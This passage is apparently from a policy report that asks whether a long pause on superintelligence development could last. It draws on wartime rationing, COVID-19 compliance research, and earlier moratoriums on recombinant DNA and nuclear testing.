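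People could also approve of rationing without wanting more of it. When asked whether the government should cut any ration to free up shipping, 62% said no and 20% said yes. More than half of those who said yes named cheese, whose ration the government had temporarily doubled, or certain tinned goods. People who supported the system in principle were reluctant to give up anything else they valued, and a poll on a pause could hide the same reluctance if it doesn't mention what people would have to give up.

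American rationing relied on local boards, which could give extra rations to people with unusual needs. A neighbour who knew that someone had a long drive to work could judge a request for more petrol better than an official in Washington. The government also charged about one business in fifteen with illegal dealing and gave one in five some kind of warning, according to figures quoted by the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank.

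Britain had less cheating on price controls than the United States. Public spirit helped, especially when the rules were hard to break, but Mills and Rockoff (1987), in *Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom*, considered several explanations and concluded that tighter control mattered most. British officials regulated every stage of production, limited the range of goods factories could make, and spent relatively more on enforcement.

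Governments also gave ordinary people ways to take part. Americans searched their homes for old rubber, though Rockoff finds that this did more for morale than for the supply of tyres. They saved cooking fat because they had heard that explosives factories needed it, but the factories needed only a small fraction of the country's fat. Soap companies paid for the campaign because they feared that soap rationing would teach customers to use less. Even a symbolic task for citizens would be hard to invent during a pause on building superintelligence, since nearly all the work would fall to a few companies and inspectors.

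### Profits for companies and taxes for the rich

American companies had strong financial reasons to cooperate. Under many contracts, the government repaid whatever a company spent and added a profit. It also paid for much of the new factory space. Company profits after tax and inflation passed their 1929 level in 1941 and stayed above it through 1944. Rockoff thinks the rush for contracts, which he compares to the California gold rush, did more to convert the economy than central planning did.

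A pause would forbid AI companies from making their most promising product and give them nothing in return unless governments paid them. Governments could buy some cooperation by funding safety research or compensating the owners of idle chips. Wartime governments spent heavily to get the same kind of cooperation.

High profits were hard to defend while other people were risking their lives. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that mass conscription created a demand to tax the rich. Supporters of such taxes usually say that the rich can afford them, while opponents reply that fairness means treating everyone alike. Conscription gave supporters another argument, that a state that drafts the sons of the poor should also tax the rich. This persuaded many people who were unmoved by arguments about ability to pay.

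*War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2021) uses data from up to 18 countries and finds that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent the increase. AI companies and their investors have enormous resources, so a government might find them much harder to overrule than those elites.

The high tax rates lasted long after the war. The top American rate stayed above 80% until 1963, although deductions meant that few people paid close to that on their whole income. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, defenders of high taxes found their case harder to make as memories of the war faded. How long the rates lasted is encouraging for supporters of a pause, because it suggests that a restriction on a small minority can survive for almost twenty years after the emergency that justified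 it. But a pause would conscript nobody, so its supporters could not use the argument that had made the taxes acceptable.

### Cheating and strikes

Many Americans who supported price control also evaded it. Manufacturers made chocolate bars smaller and used cheaper ingredients. Clothing companies stopped making their cheapest lines, so poorer families had to buy more expensive ones at legal prices. Secret slaughterhouses supplied restaurants with illegal meat, and customers without ration coupons could buy it at "meat easies", named after the speakeasies of Prohibition. The black market in meat grew as the war went on, and Rockoff thinks it weakened support for the controls.

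Unions had promised not to strike and employers not to lock workers out. In return, the government controlled prices as well as wages. Workers, especially coal miners, still held many unofficial strikes, and the government responded to some by seizing the companies involved.

Britons cheated on rationing too. Singleton (2000), reviewing *Austerity in Britain* by the historian Ina Zweiniger-Bargielowska, reports that officials suspected 90% of claims for lost ration books were fraudulent, but usually issued new ones because they couldn't prove it. People condemned black marketeers but saw little wrong with an occasional favour from a shopkeeper. Singleton's own grandfather, a stonemason in Lancashire, took fresh meat from farmers in part payment for headstones. Another reviewer, Smith (2002), thinks Zweiniger-Bargielowska's evidence undermines the traditional belief that the war united British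 society.

*Black Market Britain, 1939-1955* (Roodhouse, 2013) argues that Britons restrained themselves even when they broke the law, so widespread evasion did not undermine austerity. Food rationing could tolerate some evasion because if a tenth of the meat was diverted to the black market, the other nine-tenths still reached the shops. A pause on advanced AI could tolerate less, since a single secret project could defeat it.

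### How American controls collapsed

The unions' promise not to strike covered only the war. After Japan surrendered in August 1945, car workers, steelworkers, miners, railway workers and Hollywood actors went on strike. They argued that the government had held wages down while companies found ways around the price controls. Officials could end a strike by allowing higher wages and prices in that industry, but each exception made it harder to refuse the next. Ranchers who expected controls to end kept their animals off the market, and the public blamed the government for the meat shortage.

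Prices rose at an annual rate of 3.5% while price controls were at their strictest, from April 1942 to June 1946. Over the next six months they rose at an annual rate of 28%. In November 1946 the Republicans won control of Congress. Rockoff calls wartime controls "wasting assets" because they depended on patriotism that faded after victory.

Governments enforcing a pause would face similar pressure for exceptions. Companies might ask to build better AI for medicine or for defending against cyberattacks, and some of their requests would be reasonable. The American experience suggests that a few generous exceptions could damage the whole system if other companies concluded that only they were still making a sacrifice.

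### British rationing after the war

Britain kept its controls much longer. The table shows when it rationed some common foods.

| Food | Rationing began | Rationing ended |
|---|---|---|
| Butter | January 1940 | May 1954 |
| Meat | March 1940 | July 1954 |
| Tea | July 1940 | October 1952 |
| Sweets and chocolate | July 1942 | April 1949, then again from August 1949 to February 1953 |
| Bread | July 1946 | July 1948 |

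Winston Churchill refused to ration bread during the war because he thought it would be a symbolic blow to morale, according to the food history site CooksInfo. The Labour government that replaced his in 1945 began rationing it fourteen months after victory in Europe. Ministers cited a world food shortage, Britain's lack of foreign currency, and the need to feed starving Germans. Many people could not see why they had to eat less in peacetime, partly to feed a country that had recently bombed them.

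Opposition began before bread coupons came into use. Nearly 1,000 members of the British Housewives' League met in London and voted no confidence in the government's food policy (Papers Past's *Housewives Incensed*). After two days of rationing, a bakers' leader in Plymouth complained that the city had wasted more bread than in the whole previous year (Papers Past's *Chaotic Situation*). About half of the 5,300 bakers who answered a national survey said they had tried to collect all the coupons and failed. Some had sold surplus bread without coupons or given it to pigs (Papers Past's *Bread Rationing*).

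For all this trouble, rationing saved little bread. In July 1948 a minister told Parliament that flour deliveries per person had been 6% lower over the past year than in the year before rationing began, though rationing may not have caused the fall (Hansard, *Bread Rationing*, 1948). Officials had already discussed ending it. In a draft letter to the finance minister, Broadley (1948), a senior official at the Ministry of Food, called the bread scheme "loose". He warned that if rationing was still in force when American aid began under the Marshall Plan, the Americans would treat the rationed amount as all that Britain needed, and the country might be stuck with that amount for years. Restrictions can last partly because other governments base their plans on them.

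Women were less tolerant of austerity than men, according to Singleton. They did most of the queuing and cooking, and often gave part of their own rations to their husbands and children, while many men could buy extra meals at work. Zweiniger-Bargielowska (1994) argues in *Rationing, austerity and the Conservative party recovery after 1945* that the Conservatives deliberately built their recovery on this discontent by promising to "set the people free" from controls. Labour's majority fell from 146 seats in 1945 to five in 1950, and the Conservatives won the election of October 1951.

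Rationing was only one reason Labour lost the 1951 election. Labour won over 200,000 more votes than the Conservatives and their allies, but its support was spread less efficiently among constituencies. The Liberal Party had also put up far fewer candidates than in 1950, and many of its former voters turned to the Conservatives. Almost half of voters still voted for the party of austerity. But a government can lose power while keeping most of its supporters, and a party that promised to end an AI pause would need to win only one close election.

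The Conservatives then took almost three years to end rationing, because supplies were still short and lifting controls too soon could backfire. Labour had stopped rationing sweets in April 1949, but people bought so many that it had to ration them again four months later. Fear of a similar rush could make a government hesitate to end a pause.

British food rationing lasted about fourteen and a half years, longer than the ten-year slowdown in Plan A but less than half as long as a 30-year pause. It continued through three changes of prime minister and three general elections, in 1945, 1950 and 1951. After the war, its justification changed from the danger of invasion to a shortage of food and foreign currency, whose effects anyone could see in the shops.

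Even so, people disputed whether the hardship was necessary. The economist Roy Harrod published a book in 1947 called *Are These Hardships Necessary?* Singleton thinks the strictest food rationing was unnecessary, because Britain could have imported less American tobacco, which the government never rationed, or spent less on keeping troops abroad. During a long pause on AI, critics could also ask whether the sacrifices were necessary, with even less evidence to settle the question. If no catastrophe happened, it would be hard to tell whether the pause had prevented one or none had been coming.

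### Countries that did not hold together

Some countries have collapsed under the strain of war, though people who use the Second World War as an example tend to remember those that endured it. Russia collapsed during the First World War, even though it had a huge population and was fighting an enemy on its own territory. Its factories switched to making weapons and had little to sell to the peasants, who then had less reason to sell their grain, and the cities went hungry. In early 1917 protests over bread spread through the capital, soldiers refused to put them down, and the tsar abdicated. The new government tried to keep fighting, but many soldiers refused. The Bolsheviks took power that autumn after promising peace, and in March 1918 they signed a treaty that surrendered vast territories to Germany and its allies.

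In the First World War, Russia collapsed first, then Austria-Hungary, then Germany, in order from poorest to richest. *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison, 2004) finds that countries' pre-war wealth explains most of the variation in how well they mobilised in both world wars. Richer countries could move workers off the land without starving, and they had the officials and railways to distribute what they produced.

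A growing threat did not reliably produce a greater effort. Italy never devoted much more than a fifth of its national income to the war, even when the fighting reached its soil, because the Allies had cut off the imports its factories needed. The Soviet Union was also poor, and by Harrison's account it should have collapsed when Germany invaded in 1941. It held together through national feeling and leadership, but also through coercion and a system that stopped farmers from withholding food.

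These cases weaken the claim that societies will make large sacrifices whenever they think survival is at stake. Some societies wanted to resist and couldn't, and others kept going partly because people were forced to. The United States and China would not face this problem in the same form, since a pause would leave their farms and factories running. Russia's experience is more relevant to what happens when people stop believing their government's demands are worth the suffering.

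### How a pause differs from a war

Rockoff suspects that people will sacrifice far more to fight human attackers than to fight a danger they can't picture as a person, though he admits this is an assumption. Britons in 1940 could see German bombers overhead, but people living through a successful pause would have no attacker to see.

People could also picture how the war would end. They did not know when, but they knew what victory would look like and could follow the armies' progress on a map. This made it easier to wait for things they wanted. About 85 million Americans bought war bonds, and many planned to spend their savings on a car or a house when peace came. People in a pause with no agreed condition for ending it would have little to plan for, and those who were old or seriously ill might not live to see it end.

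Wartime sacrifice produced weapons, and a government could count the aircraft leaving its factories to show the public that their efforts were working. It could also expect those weapons to protect the country if an ally dropped out. Under a pause, each great power would have to give up a technology that might be a decisive weapon and trust that its rival had done the same. The war effort also created jobs, and American unemployment fell from 14.6% in 1940 to 1.2% in 1944. If work on new AI stopped, some researchers and construction workers would lose their jobs, although the pause might protect many other people from being replaced by better AI.

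Supporters of a pause can reply, with good reason, that they are asking for much less. Nobody would have to fight or live on rations. Societies that accepted conscription and hundreds of thousands of deaths in wartime might also accept slower progress in a technology that many of their people already distrust.

The difference in financial cost between a pause and the war could shrink over time, though. American defence spending from 1941 to 1945 added up to about 1.26 years of output. Suppose a pause reduced yearly growth from 3% to 2%. The economy would be about 1% smaller than otherwise after one year and 5% smaller after five. After 16 years, the losses would add up to the same 1.26 years of output. If the pause reduced growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, reaching that total would take about half a century. People would probably feel these losses much less than wartime ones,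 because their incomes would still be rising and they would never have owned what they were missing.

Fairness was the main reason Britons gave for accepting rationing, and even a small burden can be unfair. Governments could give everyone an equal share of butter, but they could not divide the harm from an AI pause equally. Most people would hardly notice it, some investors would lose fortunes, and a patient whose disease better AI might have cured could die.

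Rockoff thinks a smaller war is a better model than the Second World War for a policy that costs a little each year for decades. The Cold War may be an even closer match. The United States spent 13.2% of its GDP on defence in 1952, during the Korean War, and 9.5% in 1968, during the Vietnam War. In 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up, it still spent 4.6%. For more than forty years, American voters kept electing governments that paid for protection against a nuclear attack that never came. That is as long as many proposed pauses, and people largely had to imagine the danger. However, the spending was meant to keep the United States ahead of a rival, whereas a pause would require it to stop AI development together with a rival.

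## COVID-19 restrictions and how long people kept to them

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments asked nearly everyone to change how they lived, often at a few days' notice, whereas the Cold War had mostly cost voters money. Technology companies and pollsters recorded the response almost daily, so researchers can trace how quickly people accepted the restrictions and how their behaviour changed over the following months.

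### Spring 2020

By early April 2020, governments had ordered or asked about half of the world's population to stay at home. Researchers at Oxford University scored each government's restrictions from 0 to 100 on a *stringency index*, which covers measures such as closing schools, banning gatherings and limiting travel. New Zealand reached 96 that spring, and the United States reached 73. Fifteen countries hit 100 at some point in the pandemic, and only seven never went above 50, according to The Week's *What Oxford experts learned from tracking every Covid policy in the world*.

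People's movements changed just as sharply. Google used the locations of its users' phones to compare visits to different kinds of places with those in a period in January and early February. On 29 March, visits to shops, restaurants and places of entertainment were down by 94% in Italy, 85% in Britain and 47% in the United States. They were down by 24% even in Sweden, which had no general lockdown.

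Much of this change was voluntary. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses. They compared places in the same commuting area but on opposite sides of a county or state border, where only one government had ordered businesses to close. Customer traffic fell by 60 percentage points, but they attribute only 7 of those points to legal restrictions. Traffic began falling before the orders, fell further in counties with more deaths, and shifted from busy shops to quieter ones. Traffic recovered only modestly when states lifted their orders. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Research update drivers of economic decline* reports similar results for two later periods.

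The comparison may understate the influence of governments, because a national declaration of emergency could frighten people on both sides of a border. Still, it suggests that people stayed at home mainly because they feared infection, and staying at home protected them. An AI company that stopped training new models would get no such protection if its rivals carried on, and people could not protect themselves from a superintelligence by avoiding chatbots. A pause would therefore depend on enforcement much more than the early lockdowns did.

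### How behaviour changed during the first year

Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021) ran the widest study of adherence over time, *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*. They measured how behaviour changed from the first month of compulsory restrictions, adjusting for how strict the rules were at each point. They used 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries, collected between April and November 2020, and Google's phone data from 124 countries.

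| Behaviour | Change after 5 to 6 months | Change at the last measurement (7 to 9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings (five-point scale) | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out (five-point scale) | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask (five-point scale) | +0.73 | +0.99 |
| Time spent at home | −6.8 percentage points | −6.0 percentage points |
| Visits to shops and places of recreation | +19.3 percentage points | +15.6 percentage points |

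People kept their distance less as time went on, though distancing rose slightly again in the autumn. Over the same period, they wore masks more and more. Petherick and colleagues suggest that distancing gets harder with each month away from friends, while masks bother people less once they are used to them.

The researchers don't claim to know why distancing declined. People may have grown tired of it, become less afraid, run short of money, or seen the police enforcing the rules less. A shortage of money alone is a poor explanation, because visits to shops and places of recreation rose by 21.5 points in rich countries and only 14.7 in poor ones. Changes in death rates explained much of the autumn recovery but not the earlier decline.

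Compliance fell more where people had less trust in strangers. Visits to shops and places of recreation rose by as much as 24.2 points where this trust was low, compared with 15.1 where it was high. Trust in public institutions had almost no effect on the decline in compliance. Distancing is worth the trouble mainly if other people do it too, so people who expected strangers to break the rules had less reason to keep following them. Governments in a pause would face the same problem, and could use inspections to make up for some of their lack of trust in each other.

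In *Lockdown Fatigue*, Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio (2021) studied 152 countries until the end of 2020 to see whether lockdowns became less effective over time. On average, a large tightening of the rules (one standard deviation on the stringency index) cut deaths by up to 75% from the number expected without it. In countries that had already spent 120 days under strict restrictions (an index score of at least 70), tightening the rules prevented a smaller share of deaths.

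It is less clear that fatigue was the cause. After 120 days of strict restrictions, new ones seemed to reduce people's movements by less than before, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Their effect on how fast the virus spread did not change significantly either. Reduced movement also prevented fewer deaths than it had at first. Goldstein and colleagues think people may have become careless in other ways, such as about masks, although Petherick and colleagues found that mask-wearing was rising. Goldstein and colleagues also accept that better testing and treatment may have made lockdowns matter less. Their results are good evidence that long lockdowns brought diminishing returns, but only weak evidence that the public had stopped cooperating.

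### The argument over fatigue

British officials had worried about fatigue before the restrictions began. In March 2020 some people argued for delaying the first lockdown because they thought the public would obey strict rules only for a short time. Many behavioural scientists objected that nobody had shown this. That October, Michie and West (2020) wrote in *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19* that Britain had still not seen the kind of fall in compliance that “fatigue” implied.

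The psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury made the fullest case against the idea of pandemic fatigue in January 2021, as England and Scotland began another lockdown. They wrote in *Pandemic fatigue* that at least 90% of people in Britain were following the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time. In a poll that month, 85% supported the new lockdown and 77% thought it should have started sooner. Reicher and Drury attributed the belief that others were breaking the rules to news coverage, which reported house parties but not people spending the evening at home.

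Self-isolation was the main exception. Only about 18% of people with the virus, or in contact with someone who had it, stayed at home as instructed. Reicher and Drury blame a lack of means. During the first lockdown, the poorest people were three times less likely than the richest to isolate themselves, but just as willing to. New York gave people in isolation money, food, hotel rooms and care for their pets, and as many as 95% complied. The 95% figure comes partly from an adviser to the city's mayor, so it needs some caution, but willingness clearly doesn't replace the week's wages a worker may lose by staying at home.

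The two sides disagree partly because they measured different things. Reicher and Drury describe how many people were following the rules at a given time, while Petherick and colleagues describe how behaviour changed from its starting point. In March 2020 many people did more than the law required, and by the summer some of them did only what it required. Phone data would have shown them going out more, although they had broken no rule. Nine people in ten could also follow the rules "most of the time" while making more exceptions than before.

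The two sides also used different evidence. In Petherick and colleagues' surveys, distancing fell by about 15% from its starting level, whereas in the phone data, the early change in people's movements shrank by almost half. People may have overstated their distancing to pollsters or not noticed it slipping. Reicher and Drury relied partly on observations in public places, which cannot show what people did in each other's homes.

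Researchers still disagree about whether willingness itself wears out. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* surveyed 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany and found that wearier people reported following health advice less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, participants who were made to feel more fatigued said they were less likely to follow the advice. But the experiment measured what people intended to do, not how they behaved over months. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* followed 20,475 people in the Netherlands from December 2020 to March 2022. Their support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic, while their behaviour was mostly stable.

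Compliance fatigue was therefore real but weaker than the British officials had feared. Most people could keep up burdensome rules for a year or more, though less strictly than at first. The dispute also matters for policy, because a government can use money and practical help to keep a policy going if people lack the means to comply, but may have to shorten or relax it if they lack the will. Leading AI companies have ample means to comply with a pause, so their difficulty would be a lack of will. Means would matter more for a laid-off construction worker, or a country that had staked its growth on data centres.

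How long people expect a restriction to last affects their support from the start. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which a longer lockdown reduced public acceptance more than a wider or less flexible one. This gives leaders a reason to promise short restrictions. In March 2020 the White House announced "15 Days to Slow the Spread" and then extended the guidelines by a month. Supporters of an AI pause might also find it easier to win a six-month pause and keep renewing it, but each renewal would give opponents a new chance to end it and to say that the public had been misled.

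### Fatigue and political anger

People can also obey a rule while growing angrier with the government that made it. For *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues surveyed 49,116 people in the United States and seven European countries between September 2020 and July 2021. They asked how strongly people agreed that they could not keep up with the restrictions much longer, and converted the answers to a 0–100 scale.

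Fatigue rose by about 5.8 points every six months, after adjusting for deaths and the strictness of the rules, but it levelled off in most of the countries in the spring of 2021, so the trend cannot simply be extended to five years. Stricter rules increased fatigue and rising deaths reduced it, so people seem to have felt the burden least when they could see the reason for it. Fatigue was much more closely linked to loneliness than to anything else in the survey, and a pause on AI would not stop people from seeing their friends.

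The most tired people scored almost 40 points higher than the least tired on a similar scale of opposition to the restrictions. Some of this gap arose because people who already distrusted politicians also found the rules harder to bear. To get around this, Jørgensen and colleagues interviewed some people more than once and looked at what happened when their fatigue changed. Going from the bottom of the fatigue scale to the top raised opposition to the restrictions by 11.6 points, support for protests by 8.7 and distrust of the government by 3.8. These changes are much smaller, but fatigue is more likely to have caused them.

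*The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* found that support for the political system fell in four Western democracies during the crisis, while social solidarity held up. Anger at the authorities is more dangerous for a pause than quiet disobedience, because ordinary people could hardly break a ban on training advanced AI but could vote out the government that enforced it.

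### New Zealand's way out

New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus instead of slowing it. On 25 March 2020, with about 200 known cases, the government closed most workplaces and told people to stay at home. The lockdown lasted nearly five weeks. By June the virus had stopped spreading within the country, and people went back to offices, restaurants and rugby matches. The border stayed shut to most foreigners, and returning citizens spent two weeks in guarded hotels. That October, Jacinda Ardern's Labour Party won 50% of the vote, its best result in decades.

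For the next ten months, most people felt little of the policy and a minority bore most of the burden, as would happen in an AI pause. Tourism companies lost their foreign customers. Citizens abroad had to enter a lottery for a hotel room before they could come home, and some missed the deaths of their parents. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the lottery had unjustifiably limited citizens' right to enter their own country. But the people who bore the burden were too few, and many of them too far away, to overturn a policy that the majority liked.

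Vaccines gave New Zealand a way to end its elimination policy, but an outbreak forced the government to start before it was ready. The more contagious Delta variant arrived in August 2021, and a strict lockdown failed to eliminate it. On 4 October, when only about half of the eligible population was fully vaccinated, Ardern announced a gradual move away from elimination. The government then set a vaccination target of 90% and kept Auckland, the largest city, under restrictions until December, 107 days in total. The country reached 90% that month and reopened its border in stages, finishing in July 2022.

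By the end of 2021, only about 50 of New Zealand's five million people had died of COVID-19. Most estimates put total excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) from 2020 to 2023 close to zero. The restrictions gave scientists time to develop vaccines, and the government used that time to vaccinate people before most of them were exposed to the virus.

Supporters of an AI pause hope for this outcome, but the condition for ending COVID-19 restrictions was unusually clear. Scientists had made vaccines for many other diseases, and several teams were testing one for COVID-19 within months. Officials could count how many people had received a vaccine, and trials could measure how well it worked, whereas no comparable trial exists for a method of making superintelligence safe.

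New Zealand's success did not prevent a backlash either. Beginning in February 2022, people protesting against vaccine mandates for some jobs occupied the grounds of Parliament for more than three weeks, until the police removed them. Labour's share of the vote fell to 27% in the 2023 election, though voters were also unhappy about the cost of living.

### China's way out

China's policy, known as zero-COVID, lasted much longer. It began on 23 January 2020 with a 76-day lockdown of Wuhan. For most of the next two years, officials contained each outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns, and most Chinese people, like most New Zealanders, lived fairly normally.

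The Omicron variant spread too easily for this to continue, and officials had to shut down more places for longer to contain it. In the spring of 2022 they confined most of Shanghai's 25 million residents to their homes for about two months, and some ran short of food. In *Prevalence and influencing factors of pandemic fatigue among Chinese public in Xi'an*, nearly half of 1,354 residents surveyed in January and February 2022 reported pandemic fatigue. Their main complaint was being sick of hearing about COVID-19. Xi'an had just been through a strict lockdown, so the figure may not describe the whole country. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* suggests that repeated lockdowns and mass testing in 2022 may have made fatigue worse.

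On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had stopped the victims from escaping, but officials denied this. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and some protesters called on President Xi Jinping to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions.

The protests probably hastened the end of the restrictions, but they were not the only cause. The government had started to loosen the rules on 11 November, before the fire. Infections had since reached a record, and local governments were struggling to pay for testing. Officials may have decided that they could no longer contain the virus. The authoritarian government had kept severe restrictions in place for almost three years, longer than any democracy, but it had also stifled the criticism that might have led it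 to plan a safer exit.

| | New Zealand | China |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the elimination policy | About 18 months | Almost three years |
| Vaccination when the policy changed | About half of eligible people fully vaccinated | About two-thirds of people over 80 fully vaccinated, and 40% with a booster |
| Speed of reopening | About ten months, in stages | About one month |

China abandoned its zero-COVID policy without protecting older people well enough, although it had been vaccinating people for two years and the government knew a safe exit required it. In May 2022, researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere had estimated that an uncontrolled Omicron wave could kill about 1.55 million people, most of them unvaccinated and over 60.

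Nobody knows how many people died. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks, which excluded deaths at home. John Ioannidis and colleagues applied death rates from the Omicron waves in South Korea and Hong Kong to the ages of China's population, and estimated at most 620,000 to 990,000 deaths if everyone became infected. In February 2023, the *New York Times* compared estimates from four academic teams, which used various epidemic models and mostly arrived at 1 to 1.5 million. Hong Xiao and colleagues counted obituaries of staff at three Chinese universities and used internet searches about death to extend the result to the rest of the country. They estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in two months, with a plausible range from 710,000 to 4.4 million. The range is so wide partly because university staff are not typical of China's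 population.

Even 1.87 million deaths would be about 1,300 per million people in China, while the United States had recorded about 3,300 per million by then. Zero-COVID therefore probably saved a great many lives, mostly by delaying infection until vaccines existed and the virus had become less deadly. But better preparation could have prevented many of the deaths that came when the policy ended.

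A pause on AI could fail as China's COVID-19 restrictions did if governments kept it up for years without solving the safety problem and then dropped it within weeks. China could survive its mistake because Omicron killed a small fraction of the people it infected.

### Powers and distrust that remained

Most of the emergency measures ended. Britain's Parliament had to renew the temporary powers in its Coronavirus Act every six months, and most of those that remained expired in March 2022. Hungary was an important exception, where the government used the pandemic to rule by decree. As that emergency was ending in May 2022, the government declared a new one because of the war in Ukraine, which let it continue ruling by decree.

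Some restrictions also lasted longer because the people they affected had little political influence. The United States expelled migrants at its borders under a public health rule known as Title 42 from March 2020 until May 2023, long after Americans had gone back to bars and football stadiums. Other governments used tools they had built against the virus for new purposes. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou changed the health codes on bank customers' phones to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. A critic of Plan A fears similar misuse by data-centre inspectors.

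By early 2023, however, at least 30 US states had passed laws limiting the authority of public health officials, according to a *Washington Post* analysis. This is the opposite of Higgs's ratchet, in which emergencies leave governments permanently larger. A failed or unpopular pause might likewise make it harder to restrict AI later, even if the danger became clearer.

Trust in doctors and scientists also fell. Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed more than 440,000 American adults and found that the share with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals dropped from 72% in April 2020 to 40% in January 2024. Pew found that confidence in scientists fell less, from 87% of Americans in April 2020 to 73% in late 2023, then recovered slightly to 76% a year later. The pandemic was not the only cause, and trust had been unusually high in the spring of 2020, but a pause might depend on people continuing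 to believe scientists for decades.

### Restraint without a daily death count

During the pandemic, people could check the death count every evening, and they became less tired of the rules when the count rose. People would have no comparable figure to check during a successful pause on AI.

New Zealand had few COVID-19 deaths, but its people could see from Italy and Britain what their own policy was preventing. By 2022, comparison with other countries made China's policy look worse. Chinese viewers of the World Cup that November saw crowds without masks in Qatar while their own cities were locking down. During a worldwide pause on advanced AI, people would have no country without a pause to compare their own with, unless one broke the agreement. Other countries would want to follow that country if it prospered, but support for the pause would probably grow if it had a serious accident and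 the world survived.

The strongest argument that a pause would last longer than a lockdown is that most people would give up very little. People who already have a capable chatbot may find it easier to go without a better one than to wear a mask, and mask-wearing kept rising throughout 2020. The burden would build up mainly for AI companies, their investors, and patients waiting for new treatments.

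Lockdowns hurt businesses badly too, but many restaurants and airlines had already lost customers who were afraid of infection, and governments gave them money to stay in business. The United States alone lent businesses about $800 billion through its Paycheck Protection Program and forgave most of the debt. AI companies in a pause would still have customers who wanted better models, and no reason to expect that demand to disappear.

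## Past moratoriums on dangerous technologies

Agreements to hold back a dangerous technology have mostly bound a few governments or laboratories, whereas pandemic rules bound nearly everyone. Some of these agreements failed within three years, and others have lasted for decades, in some cases even though not everyone obeyed them.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and to copy the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop the work in case it spread a cancer-causing gene among people (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Mertz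 gave up the experiment.

By 1973 other researchers had made recombinant DNA much easier to produce. On 26 July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. No law required anyone to comply and many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

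The moratorium on recombinant DNA research lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued the rules in July 1976 and could withhold money from anyone who broke them. The riskiest permitted experiments needed airlocks and protective clothing. Some had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

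The scientists at Asilomar let recombinant DNA research resume before it had been proven safe. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that they had little data. They found a way to contain the experiments and then learned from the results. NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978, and by 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). Supporters of an AI pause would welcome a similar outcome, but weakened bacteria are much easier to contain than a superintelligence would be.

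The moratorium only briefly delayed most researchers, but a few lost more. In November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. The application left out Mertz and another student, John Morrow, although both had contributed to the method.

Compliance weakened once there was money to be made. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory kept working with the results after it discovered the breach, and destroyed them only later. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Boyer's company, Genentech, built an artificial insulin gene, which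 the rules did not cover, and won the race. A compute ceiling could similarly reward companies for finding methods that inspectors do not count.

Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later disputes, because he thought economic self-interest and conflicts over values would prevent agreement. The scientists in 1974 had acted before an organised opposition could form, whereas AI companies already have investors, customers and lobbyists.

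### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and people around the world came to fear the fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how this fear led to a moratorium. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing. That summer, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to stop for a year if the others did. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October before the moratorium began.

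The moratorium on nuclear testing held for 34 months without a treaty, while negotiators argued over inspections. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded the inspectors as spies. He later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country's position was. Both the Pentagon and the Soviet military kept pressing for new tests.

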